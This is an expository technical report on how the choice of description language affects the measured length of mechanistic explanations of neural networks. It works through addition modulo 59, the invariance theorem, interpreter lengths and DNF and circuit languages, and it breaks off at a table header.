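# Choosing a description language for measuring the length of neural network explanations

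## Explanations, lookup tables and description languages

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. The input is also a list of numbers, and it passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums, such as turning negative values into zero. The results are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input. A training procedure usually sets the weights by adjusting them in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation exactly without understanding how the network tells a cat from a dog.

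Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing account. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe it as a set of techniques for succinctly explaining what networks do by reference to their internal representations and computations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe its aim as finding "a succinct algorithmic process" behind a model's decisions on a task. Both descriptions call for succinctness, but researchers agree less on what an explanation should be made of. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and many researchers informally assume that activations encode variables ("features"), that successive layers combine the features in "circuits",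 and that the circuits carry out algorithms a person can more or less follow. Hu and colleagues list single neurons, features, circuits, the geometry of populations of neurons and trajectories over time as rival candidates for the basic parts.

Length matters most when people disagree about whether a network has learned a general algorithm or stored thousands of unrelated cases. A common test is whether anyone can write an explanation much shorter than a lookup table, which lists the output for every input separately and uses no regularity among them. Critics have said that Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, has no short algorithm. But we have to choose a language before we can count the bits in an explanation, and a different language may change the length and perhaps the conclusion.

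### Why shortness counts as evidence

The reasoning comes from data compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it is almost certainly about as long as the sequence, because the program has to contain the sequence in full. Most sequences are like this because there are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits and far fewer short descriptions. Under any code fixed in advance, at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the sequences can shrink by more than k bits. For k = 20 that is less than one in a million, so chance is not a plausible explanation when a network's behaviour shrinks by thousands of bits.

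The code has to be chosen in advance because, as Grünwald points out, anyone who has already seen the data can design a code that writes the observed sequence as a single 1. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, a note on theorems linking short descriptions to better generalisation, makes the same point more sharply by observing that the proofs rely on there being few short strings, not on shortness itself. On this view, a rule deserves credit for belonging to a small set that somebody fixed before looking at the data. Choosing a description language is one way to fix such a set, and two people who choose different languages will fix different sets.

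The philosopher Daniel Dennett also used compression to distinguish real patterns from bogus ones, but *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines his justification.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how a language model, Pythia 2.8B, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They traced the recall to five layers, with about 50,000 neurons, but could not fully explain how those layers do it. They think this is because the task is close to pure memorisation, since knowing LeBron James's team is little help in recalling Donovan Mitchell's. They argue that the only circuit-style explanation available for such a task is the full lookup table. They also point out that any neuron can be described as a table over a finite set of inputs, even in networks that generalise well. The existence of a table therefore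 doesn't show whether a network has memorised or generalised, and evidence of generalisation has to come from a much shorter description. Many tasks combine a general rule with stored cases. Most English plurals follow one rule, for example, but irregular ones such as "children" have to be stored separately.

Shortness is not sufficient either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, equate structure with compressibility but remark that a zip file does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file. A short description is evidence that some regularity exists, but a person may not be able to grasp the regularity from it.

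### Bits, codes and the running example

Addition modulo 59 illustrates these ideas. It adds two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to 58, and keeps the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Researchers have trained many small networks on tasks of this type, and the function is small enough that we can count everything.

A *description language* consists of a set of primitives, rules for combining them, and a code that gives every description a length in bits. For example, Python expressions form a description language when each character is encoded in eight bits. A *primitive* is an item that the language provides without defining it, such as the + sign in Python.

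*Code length* is the number of bits a code uses for an item. The simplest code numbers the M possible items and uses log₂ M bits for each, so one output of addition modulo 59 takes log₂ 59 = 5.88 bits. (An output written alone needs six whole bits, but outputs packed together in a long list take close to 5.88 each.) If some items are more likely than others, a better code uses −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p. A network's prediction error can therefore be measured as a code length too. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard training loss is the number of bits needed to send the right answer to someone who already has the network. If the network puts 99% probability on each correct sum, sending the answers takes about 0.0145 bits per entry, or 50 bits for the whole table.

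In a *prefix code*, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each codeword ends. In Grünwald's example, a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. If the codewords were 0, 10 and 01 instead, the string 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

*Two-part length* is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data using that model. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the inputs, and Alice sends Bob a hypothesis, then whatever else he needs to recover the outputs. Suppose a network adds modulo 59 correctly except at ten inputs. Identifying one of the 3,481 inputs takes 11.77 bits and stating its output takes another 5.88, so the ten exceptions add about 176 bits to the length of the rule. *Explanation length* in this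 report always includes such corrections, because otherwise a rule could beat a more accurate one just because it is vague.

Addition modulo 59 has 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so at 5.88 bits per output the raw lookup table takes about 20,477 bits. The Python text `(a+b)%59` has eight characters and takes 64 bits. If a network departed from the rule at 1,100 inputs, nearly a third of them, the rule plus a list of exceptions would still be slightly shorter than the table.

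The 64 bits exclude the Python interpreter, which supplies rules that someone new to Python would need to learn: + adds whole numbers, % takes a remainder, brackets come first, and the digits 5 and 9 side by side mean fifty-nine. The text also lacks an end marker, which it needs because `(a+b)%5` is a valid program for a different function. Adding one character as a marker brings the total to 72 bits. A designer could instead shorten the description by making "addition modulo 59" a primitive with a one-bit codeword, which is Grünwald's trick of naming the data after seeing them.

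The expression `(a+b)%59` describes only arithmetic and leaves out the network, which is a larger omission. Its length therefore doesn't depend on how any neural network works.

### Function, weights, mechanism, argument

"The length of an explanation" can mean the length of any of four things: the function, the weights, the mechanism or the argument. The function is only the pairing of inputs with outputs. The weights are the numbers in a particular network. The mechanism is the procedure that network uses to turn inputs into outputs. The argument is the reasoning that shows the mechanism produces the behaviour.

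The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Shaw and colleagues observe that a program's length is easy to count, but it is much less clear how to measure the complexity of the function that a network computes. One way is to encode the network's weights and measure the length of the code, but that length depends on a prior over weights, which in effect determines which weights get short codewords. Shaw and colleagues call the choice of prior potentially arbitrary.

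In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) encode a network as a list of its units, connections and weights, with each weight written as a signed fraction. This choice of code makes the weight 1/10 short, while the smaller number 0.02234 is long because it becomes 1117/50,000. In plain binary, 1/10 would lose that advantage because its expansion never terminates. Under their code, a network that perfectly models strings of some number of a's followed by equally many b's takes 139 bits. They then ran a search that could alter the weights with only a loose cap on total length. It settled on a network that behaved almost the same, with a test score within 0.2% of the optimum, but took 385 bits, nearly three times as many.

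Networks can also compute the same function through different mechanisms. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They built each procedure by hand into a transformer (the type of network used in today's language models), then generated 100 variants of each, all with accuracy of at least 96%. Comparing the models' internal activations still distinguished the procedures. On a scale where 1 means that the activations cannot distinguish two sets of models, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting procedures.

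The same holds for addition modulo 59. One network might add a and b and subtract 59 when the total is 59 or more. Another might start at b on a 59-position dial and step forward a places. A third might store all 3,481 answers. All three give the same output for every input, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. The shortest program for the function is also the same for all three, so a 64-bit program is compatible with a network that has memorised the entire table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. Only an explanation with explanatory faithfulness is evidence of whether the network runs an algorithm or stores the answers. Measures built on prediction loss do not test the intermediate steps, and Donoway and colleagues state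 that their measure concerns predictive compression, not information at the level of representations.

A proof about a network's performance can be far longer than a description of the mechanism it relies on. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The mechanism fits in a sentence: the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Proving a guaranteed minimum accuracy without using that knowledge required running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them. This took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and certified 99.92% accuracy on average over 151 networks. A proof that used part of the mechanism certified 95.31% with about 2²⁵ operations, which is millions of times fewer but still about 34 million. One that used more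 of the mechanism needed 2²¹ operations and certified only 70.2%, because the proof must use worst-case bounds for whatever the explanation leaves out. A one-sentence explanation and a proof of 2²⁵ operations may describe the same network equally well.

### How long is the table?

A lookup table is one possible baseline for the length of an explanation; another is a record of every step the network executes. Although a lookup table involves no cleverness, its length still depends on the description language we choose.

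| Way of writing addition modulo 59 | Length in bits | Can one output change alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs and the output, for every case | 61,432 | yes |
| Outputs only, in a fixed order, six bits each | 20,886 | yes |
| Outputs only, packed at 5.88 bits each | 20,477 | yes |
| Outputs only, with shorter codewords for commoner outputs | 20,477 | yes |
| Entries with a ≤ b, plus "swap a and b if needed" | 10,412 + the rule | no |
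| First row, plus "shift one place for each new row" | 347 + the rule | no |

The figure of 20,477 bits can be read as the length of the table in a code that gives the same length to every function from two numbers below 59 to a third. There are 59³⁴⁸¹ such functions, and log₂ of that number is 20,477. This figure favours the table, which takes almost 10,000 characters, or about 80,000 bits, when written as an ordinary Python list. The *margin* is the length of the lookup table minus the length of the explanation, and both should be measured in the same language. In Python text, the margin is nearly 80,000 bits. Comparing the 64-bit program with the compact table mixes two languages, but it gives a more cautious margin of about 20,400 bits.

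Entropy coding, which gives shorter codewords to more common outputs, saves nothing here because every output from 0 to 58 occurs exactly 59 times. Addition is unusual in this respect. A table that records only whether 59 divides a + b has 3,481 yes-or-no entries and takes 3,481 bits raw. Only 59 of the entries are "yes", so entropy coding reduces the table to about 431 bits, ignoring the few bits needed to state the frequencies. A margin measured against the raw table would credit the explanation with about 3,000 bits that come only from most entries being "no". The entropy-coded table is therefore the fairer comparison when some outputs are much more common than others.

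The right-hand column of the table shows which formats still count as lookup tables. In a lookup table, a person can change any single output without changing the others, so the format can hold any function of the right shape. Entropy coding passes this test because it uses only how often outputs occur, not which inputs produce them. The half-table fails because changing the entry for 3 + 5 also changes 5 + 3. The single row fails by much more, since changing one number changes 59 outputs.

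With the single row, the rule does the whole computation. Python would find an output by evaluating `row[(a+b)%59]`, which contains the complete 64-bit program. The row is just the numbers 0 to 58 in order, so looking up a number in it returns the same number, and the 347 bits that store it are unnecessary. The shift is itself modular addition, but in a language with cyclic shifts among its primitives, the rule would take only a few bits and could be mistaken for a minor detail of how the table is read.

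## The invariance theorem and the size of its constant

A writer whose language lacks cyclic shifts can define them once, and the definition takes the same number of bits however long the rest of the description is. A programmer can likewise add a whole language by writing an *interpreter*, a program that reads and runs programs in that language. The invariance theorem of Kolmogorov complexity rests on this fact. It limits how much the choice of language can change a description's length, and the limit is the same for every object. But the limit may be 200 bits or 200,000 bits, and the larger figure is almost ten times the 20,477 bits needed for the lookup table for addition modulo 59.

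### The theorem and its proof

Take two programming languages, A and B. Let K_A(x) be the length in bits of the shortest A-program that produces an object x, and let K_B(x) be the same for B. Suppose that B is a *universal language*, which means that it can run an interpreter for any other programming language and pass programs to it unchanged. Then there is a number c such that

K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c for every x.

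The number c depends on the two languages but not on x.

The proof uses an interpreter for A, written in B, that is c bits long. Putting it in front of the shortest A-program for x gives a B-program that produces x. This program has K_A(x) + c bits, so the shortest B-program for x cannot be longer than that.

If A is universal too, the same argument works with the languages swapped. The two lengths then differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter, whatever x is. This fixed limit is the *translation constant* of the two languages. For example, a single constant bounds the difference between the shortest program lengths in Lisp and Python for all strings (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). According to *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004), Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found the theorem independently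 in the 1960s. The theorem also covers programs that take inputs, such as `(a+b)%59`, which takes a and b.

The interpreter needs some kind of end marker so that B can separate it from the A-program that follows, and the choice of marker affects the size of the constant. Textbook proofs often number all possible machines and put the number of the right machine in front of the program. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff write machine number e as e zeros followed by a 1, which gives a constant of e + 1. Bédard uses a code that takes about twice as many bits as the number has binary digits. Both proofs are valid, but for machine number 1,000,000 the constant is 1,000,001 bits with the zeros and 39 bits with Bédard's code.

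### Additive optimality

A language is *additively optimal* if, for every other programming language, it needs at most a fixed number of extra bits. A language that can run every program may still fail this test. Bédard describes a machine W that can simulate any other machine but accepts programs only in unary, as a row of 1s. Each program, read as a binary number, gives the number of 1s in the row. To run a 64-bit program, W needs at least 2⁶⁴ ones, or about 18 billion billion bits. Each bit added to the program doubles the length of the row, so no fixed number of extra bits is enough, and W is not additively optimal.

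W fails because it does not pass programs along unchanged. A universal language in the sense used here does, so it is always additively optimal. The converse is false, as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, show with a machine that accepts only programs of even length. Putting either 1 or 01 in front of a program makes its length even, so the overhead is never more than two bits, but the machine cannot pass on programs of every length behind one fixed interpreter. They also prove that for every additively optimal machine there is a universal one that gives exactly the same complexity to every string. For measuring lengths, then, the distinction makes no difference. (Restricted languages, such as logical formulas without loops, cannot run interpreters at all, so the theorem does not bound the lengths of explanations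 in them.)

### How long interpreters are

The proof works with any interpreter, so it doesn't determine how big c is. To find out, someone has to write a specific interpreter and count its length. *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a language that Tromp invented in 2004 to give program lengths a simple, concrete definition. It is based on the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function. A program can define a function of one variable, apply one function to another, or refer to a variable. Binary lambda calculus (BLC) writes 00 for a definition, 01 for an application, and a row of 1s followed by a 0 for a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010, which is four bits.

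An interpreter for BLC, written in BLC, takes 232 bits. An interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny language with eight one-character commands, takes 829 bits in BLC8, a variant of BLC that reads and writes whole bytes. (In a comment on Hacker News, Tromp gives 893 bits for Brainfuck, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

Practical languages need much longer interpreters. Ikuta's *LambdaLisp* presents an interpreter for the programming language Lisp, written as a single lambda calculus function that fills 42 pages when printed. It supports 32-bit whole numbers, text, hash tables, classes with inheritance and error messages that trace the chain of function calls. In his comment, Tromp puts its length at 163,654 bits, about eight times the length of the table for addition modulo 59. Another commenter called the comparison with Brainfuck "hardly a fair comparison", because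 LambdaLisp has so many more features. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to rank programmers, but the extra features also explain the interpreter's length. Translating a modular sum through it adds the bits for class inheritance to the description, even though the sum doesn't use inheritance.

Even 163,654 bits is small compared with the length of an interpreter written in a very awkward language. Malbolge is a programming language designed to be almost impossible to use. According to a discussion on Hacker News, an interpreter for BLC written in Malbolge takes 46 megabytes, or about 368 million bits.

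Some interesting objects have programs shorter than the shortest interpreter mentioned above. Tromp gives a 167-bit BLC program that prints an endless string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s mark the prime numbers. Another program prints exactly 65,536 ones and takes 55 bits, while the compression tools gzip and bzip2 need 344 and 352 bits for the same output. If two languages differ by a few hundred bits, we can learn very little from the theorem about which of two such objects is simpler.

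The choice of primitives changes these figures even when the same person does the work. Before BLC, Tromp used combinatory logic, which builds functions without variables. Bauwens and colleagues report that the universal machine took 425 bits in combinatory logic. They also quote Tromp's bound on how many bits a pair of objects can take beyond the bits for its two parts. The constant in that bound is 1,876, compared with 657 in BLC.

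### Translating a single explanation

An interpreter's length is only an upper limit on the length that translation adds. The interpreter has to handle every possible program in A, while someone translating one explanation can just rewrite it.

For example, at 8 bits per character, the Python expression `(a+b)%59` takes 64 bits. The Lisp equivalent, `(mod (+ a b) 59)`, has 16 characters and takes 128 bits. Translating the expression directly adds 64 bits and doesn't require writing a Python interpreter in Lisp.

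Translating into BLC is harder because BLC has no numbers, addition or remainders. The usual solution is to represent the number n as a function that repeats an action n times. A term can then keep a position on a dial with 59 places, move it forward a + b times, and read the final position. This term takes 216 bits in BLC, 78 of which define the number 58. Translating directly from Lisp therefore adds 88 bits, while going through LambdaLisp adds 163,654.

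The length added by translation is that of the shorter method, either including an interpreter for A or translating directly. For short explanations, direct translation will usually add less. The interpreter adds less when an explanation is long and uses many of A's features, because a direct translation would then have to rebuild much of the interpreter anyway. For example, a thousand pages of Lisp might come out shorter with LambdaLisp included than rewritten by hand.

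Published interpreter lengths are upper limits in a second way, since someone may find a shorter interpreter. In the Hacker News thread, Tromp pointed out that LambdaLisp uses a wordy test for empty lists, and Ikuta agreed that the alternative would remove a lot of bits.

### When "shorter than the table" survives translation

Suppose an explanation in language A is shorter than the lookup table. How much shorter must it be for us to be sure it is still shorter in language B?

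Let E_A be the length of the explanation in A and T the length of the table. The margin in A is T − E_A. Let c_AB be the length of an interpreter for A written in B. By the argument that proves the theorem, B has a version of the explanation with at most E_A + c_AB bits. If T stays the same, the margin in B is at least

(T − E_A) − c_AB.

This is positive whenever the margin in A is larger than the translation constant c_AB, so with a fixed table the verdict carries over from A to B.

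A critic may insist on measuring the table again in B, where it might be shorter. Let T_A and T_B be the lengths of the shortest tables in the two languages, and c_BA the length of an interpreter for B written in A. Anyone who has the table in B can put this interpreter in front of it and get a table in A. It is still a table, because changing one entry still changes only one output. So T_A is at most T_B + c_BA, which means that moving to B can shorten the table by at most c_BA bits. The explanation may grow by c_AB while the table shrinks by c_BA, and the margin in B is at least

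(T_A − E_A) − c_AB − c_BA.

The margin now has to exceed the sum of the constants in both directions.

This stricter test is unnecessary for many tables. A format that gives equally long tables to all functions of the same shape as addition modulo 59 needs at least 20,477 bits per table in any language. Only formats that give some functions shorter tables than others, as entropy coding does, need to be measured again.

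Here is the simpler test applied to the interpreters above, with the table fixed at 20,477 bits. The Brainfuck program has 103 characters, including an end marker for Tromp's interpreter, and 59 of them are plus signs that build the number 59. The x86-64 row uses a 521-byte interpreter by Justine Tunney, written in machine code for ordinary desktop processors. Ikuta runs LambdaLisp on it.

| Explanation of addition modulo 59 | Its length in bits | Interpreter used | Interpreter length in bits | Guaranteed margin in bits |
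|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLC term | 216 | BLC, written in BLC | 232 | 20,029 |
| Brainfuck program | 824 | Brainfuck, written in BLC8 | 829 | 18,824 |
| BLC term | 216 | BLC, written in x86-64 machine code | 4,168 | 16,093 |
| Lisp expression | 128 | Lisp, written in BLC | 163,654 | none |
| BLC term | 216 | BLC, written in Malbolge | about 368 million | none |

The verdict holds by a wide margin in the top three rows. In the Lisp row the theorem guarantees nothing, and even an explanation of zero bits would fail the test. But passing the test is sufficient for the verdict to hold, not necessary, so failing it doesn't show that the verdict changes. We already know that the verdict is the same in Lisp and BLC, because the direct translation takes 216 bits and leaves a margin of 20,261 bits.

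The stricter test is harder to apply because people rarely write interpreters in both directions. Tromp leaves writing a BLC8 interpreter in Brainfuck as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers". If we take 20,477 bits as a cautious figure for the table in Brainfuck, the guarantee holds if somebody can write that interpreter in fewer than 2,353 characters.

These worries disappear for larger tables. The table for addition modulo p takes p² log₂ p bits, while the rule grows by only one character for each new digit of p. From p = 151 upwards, the table is longer than the Lisp expression and the whole LambdaLisp interpreter combined. With the Malbolge interpreter, the table becomes longer near p = 5,450. This is why textbooks call the constant irrelevant for large enough objects. A network trained on addition modulo 59 is a small object, and interpretability researchers often choose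 small tasks like this because they can study them completely, so they tend to work where the constant matters most.

### A one-bit program for anything

The theorem does not limit how strange a universal language can be. For any universal language U and any object x, such as a table of 3,481 random outputs, we can define a language V that prints x and stops if a program begins with 1. If the program begins with 0, V runs the rest as a program in U.

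V is universal because U is universal and every program in U works in V with one extra bit. Yet V also has a one-bit program for x, which has no regularity. The same construction works for any other object, so every object has a one-bit description in some universal language. This is the same trick as making "addition modulo 59" a primitive, except that the object doesn't need to have any structure.

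The theorem still holds for U and V, but the constant is large in one direction. An interpreter for V written in U must be able to print x, so it contains a description of x. If x is a random table, the interpreter will take about 20,477 bits, which cancels essentially all of the 20,476-bit margin in V. Under the survival rule, a person who works in U therefore has no reason to accept the one-bit explanation. Someone who knows only V can't tell from program length that a one-bit program for a memorised table is any worse than a one-bit program for a sum.

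Less extreme constructions show that an exact length means little. Bauwens and colleagues point out that some universal machines give every string an even complexity and others give every string an odd one.

### Kolmogorov's expectation

Kolmogorov knew about this freedom when he published the theorem in 1965. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote his reply, in which he doubted that anyone could pick a particular universal language without being arbitrary, but expected "reasonable" choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be well defined for practical purposes. A difference of a few hundred bits is negligible for a novel of around three million characters, but not for an eight-character formula.

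Leonid Levin, who developed the theory further, wanted a much smaller constant. As Bauwens and colleagues recount, he noted that complexity often appears in an exponent, where a constant of only a few tens of bits would be acceptable. In statistical testing, for example, suppose an event has probability p if a coin is fair. To judge how strongly the event counts against fairness, one can multiply p by 2 to the power of the event's complexity, which corrects for the number of equally simple events that might have happened instead. An uncertainty of 10 bits in the complexity changes the result by a factor of about 1,000, and 232 bits changes it by a factor of about 10⁷⁰.

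Levin proposed a specific universal language and thought that some version of it might reduce the constant to several tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues know of no later practical or theoretical use of this language, and other attempts to find a natural machine have not produced an agreed standard. They roughly guess that typical constants are between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, because an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers.

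The measured interpreters for BLC and Brainfuck match Kolmogorov's estimate of hundreds of bits, at least in the direction that Tromp measured, while LambdaLisp exceeds even the pessimistic guess. LambdaLisp does not refute Kolmogorov. That would require an object whose shortest programs in the two languages differ by tens of thousands of bits, and a long interpreter does not show that such an object exists. My Lisp expression and its BLC translation differ in length by 88 bits.

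### Estimates for short strings and network weights

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because that would require a way to decide which programs eventually stop. Researchers have to estimate it instead, which requires further choices.

The Coding Theorem Method is one way to estimate the complexity of short strings. Researchers run very large numbers of small Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, and count how often they produce each string. A string with output frequency p gets an estimated complexity of −log₂ p, so common outputs count as simple. But researchers have to choose how many symbols and internal states the machines may have, and this choice plays the same role as choosing a description language.

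The invariance theorem is almost no use for comparing 16-bit strings. In BLC, every string of n bits has a program of at most n + 4 bits, so no 16-bit string needs a program longer than 20 bits. Translation constants of several hundred bits are far larger than any difference between the shortest program lengths of two such strings. Two universal languages can therefore rank all the 16-bit strings in opposite orders without contradicting the theorem.

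Neural networks are much larger, but the estimates for them use the same small tables. The Block Decomposition Method cuts a large object into blocks, looks up the estimated complexity of each distinct block, and adds the logarithm of the number of times that block occurs. The tables only cover blocks of up to 4 × 4 bits. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, adapted the method to network weights. Earlier work had kept only the sign of each weight, but they rounded each weight to a whole number, usually of eight bits. They then grouped the bits by position, with the leading bits of all the weights in one group, the second bits in the next, and so on, estimated the complexity of each group separately, and added up the results.

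They compared three estimators on simple networks with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, trained to recognise items of clothing. As they gave the networks more training examples, accuracy on new images rose and the layered estimate fell. Neither the sign-based estimate nor the size of the weights after compression with gzip showed a meaningful relationship with learning. Whether training appeared to make the networks simpler therefore depended on the estimator. The invariance theorem doesn't cover the sign-based estimate, because it applies only to changes that lose no information, and that method discards everything except the signs. This doesn't explain the gzip result, because gzip worked on the raw weights.

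The layout of the bits can affect the complexity estimate even when no information is lost. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues built an orderly sequence of a million symbols, each with eight possible values, and then shuffled it. Shuffling destroys the order, so a useful estimator should give the shuffled sequence a clearly higher complexity. The gap was larger and more stable when they sorted the bits into layers than when they wrote them as one long string. Both layouts preserve the sequence exactly, but they group different bits into each block. Part of the problem is that there are only 65,536 different 4 × 4 blocks, so once a large object contains nearly all of them, more structure can change the estimate only through how often each block occurs. However, changing how they reshaped the weight arrays before cutting them into blocks made a negligible difference.

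They also followed a network as it learned a modular arithmetic task with modulus 97. The network fitted its training examples within the first few passes through the data but took about 1,000 passes to get unseen examples right. The layered estimate stayed high until the network generalised, then fell and kept falling, as we would expect if a short rule gradually replaced stored answers. But the estimate concerns the weights rather than the mechanism, and the clothing experiment is a reason to check whether a different estimator would show the same fall.

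## Languages that cannot be translated at a fixed cost

People who explain neural networks often use restricted languages, which the invariance theorem doesn't cover. They write lists of if-then rules, name the features a neuron responds to, or draw a circuit with a fixed number of parts. A function with a short description in one of these languages may need a much longer one in another, and the difference has no upper limit.

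A *finite transducer* is a simple example of a restricted language. It is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a string one bit at a time and writes some output at each step. Calude, Salomaa and Roblot (2010), in *Finite-State Complexity and the Size of Transducers*, measure a string by the smallest combined length of a transducer and an input that produce it. They have to count the transducer because no single transducer can imitate all the others. One of their examples is the 5,050-bit string made of 1, 01, 001 and so on, up to 99 zeros followed by a 1. They describe it in about 2,360 bits, while a 43-character line of Python (344 bits) prints the same string.

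For longer strings of this type, the Python line only needs a larger number. The transducer can't write more in one step than its description contains, so a description of S bits never produces more than S² bits of output. A string of a million bits therefore needs a transducer description of at least 1,000 bits, and a string of a trillion bits needs at least a million. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017) points out that a form of invariance holds among transducers, and that no string needs a description more than eight bits longer than itself. But these results don't limit the gap between transducers and Python.

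### Parity and AND

The gap in length can also favor either language, depending on the function. For example, given ten true-or-false inputs, *parity* is true when an odd number of them are true, and *AND* is true only when all ten are.

*Disjunctive normal form* (DNF) is a language of rules joined by "or". Each rule, or *term*, is a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "x₁ is true and x₃ is false". With ten inputs, AND needs one term, but parity needs 512. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026), a set of computer-checked proofs, shows that every term in a DNF for parity must include every input. If a term left out x₇, changing x₇ would change the parity but leave the term true, so the term would be wrong on half the cases it covered. Each term can therefore cover only one case, and 512 of the 1,024 cases have odd parity.

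The DNF for the parity of 10 inputs has 512 terms, which makes it longer than the lookup table. If a term marks each input as "must be true", "must be false" or "ignore", it takes 10 × log₂ 3 ≈ 15.85 bits. The whole DNF then takes about 8,115 bits, while a table of the 1,024 outputs takes 1,024 bits. Someone who knew only DNF would conclude that parity has no regularity.

A second language writes functions as weighted sums of parities. Let −1 stand for true and +1 for false. Multiplying any set of inputs together now gives the parity of that set. Mathematicians call these products *Fourier characters*, because they do the same job for true-or-false inputs as sine waves do for sounds. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets and therefore 1,024 characters. Parity is a single character, x₁x₂…x₁₀, with a weight of 1. AND can be written as

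AND(x) = 1 − 2 × (1 − x₁)/2 × (1 − x₂)/2 × … × (1 − x₁₀)/2.

Each fraction is 1 if its input is true and 0 if it is false, so the result is −1 (true) only when all ten inputs are true. Multiplying out the brackets gives one product for each of the 1,024 subsets of the inputs. The constant has a weight of 511/512 and every other product has a weight of plus or minus 1/512, so none of the weights is zero. With two inputs, the same calculation gives ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂, the example in O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. Choosing different weights cannot shorten the expansion, because each function has only one, as the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove.

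Allowing exceptions changes the comparison because AND is false in all but one of the 1,024 cases. It can be described as "always false, except when all ten inputs are true", which needs only a constant and one exception that takes 10 bits to identify. Exceptions help much less with parity in DNF, since any term that leaves out an input is wrong in half the cases it covers. The 1,024 weights of AND also follow an obvious pattern, but a plain list of weights can't state the pattern just once, because that would require a loop over subsets.

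Addition modulo 59 behaves like parity. Suppose each rule may test a and b separately, as in "if a is 40 and b is 30, the output is 11". Changing either number alone changes the sum, so a correct rule can cover only one pair. This holds even for more elaborate tests, such as "a is an even number above 20". The shortest set of correct rules therefore has 3,481 rules, one for each pair, which is the same as the lookup table.

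### Changing the gates

Unlike a DNF, a *circuit* can compute an intermediate result and use it several times. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2011) draw a circuit with 30 connections that computes the parity of four inputs. It finds the parity of each pair of inputs, then combines the results. Extending their design to ten inputs takes 102 connections, while the DNF takes 5,632 when counted the same way.

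Without reuse, some of this advantage disappears. A *formula* is a circuit in which each intermediate result feeds only one gate, so it has to repeat any calculation it needs twice. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) notes that unfolding a circuit into a formula can increase its size exponentially. For example, if a circuit finds the parity of ten inputs by adding one input at a time, the unfolded formula contains 1,534 input occurrences. If the circuit instead repeatedly splits the inputs into halves and combines the results, the formula contains only 112.

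The number of layers matters too. Wesonga proves that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with any fixed number of layers d ≥ 2 need a number of gates that grows exponentially with a power of the number of inputs, n^(1/(d−1)). If the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of n, a formula of polynomial size is enough. (Neural networks are not subject to this bound, because their weighted sums can do more than these gates.)

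Switching from one set of gates to another is much less disruptive. *A Simple Constructive Bound on Circuit Size Change Under Truth Table Perturbation* (2026) defines a set of gates as *complete* if circuits made from it can compute every Boolean function. To translate a circuit between two complete sets, we replace each gate with a circuit made from the other set. If the largest replacement has *k* gates, the translated circuit is at most *k* times as long as the original. For example, an XOR gate, which outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, can be replaced with a circuit of four AND, OR and NOT gates. Nine XOR gates compute the parity of ten inputs, so 36 AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to compute it.

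Changing the gate set sometimes leaves the minimum circuit size unchanged. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) shows that if NOT gates are not counted, computing a function with AND and OR takes no more gates than computing it with all two-input gates except XOR and XNOR.

The table compares parity and AND in five languages. The gates have at most two inputs.

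| Language | Parity, 10 inputs | Parity, 20 inputs | AND, 10 inputs | AND, 20 inputs |
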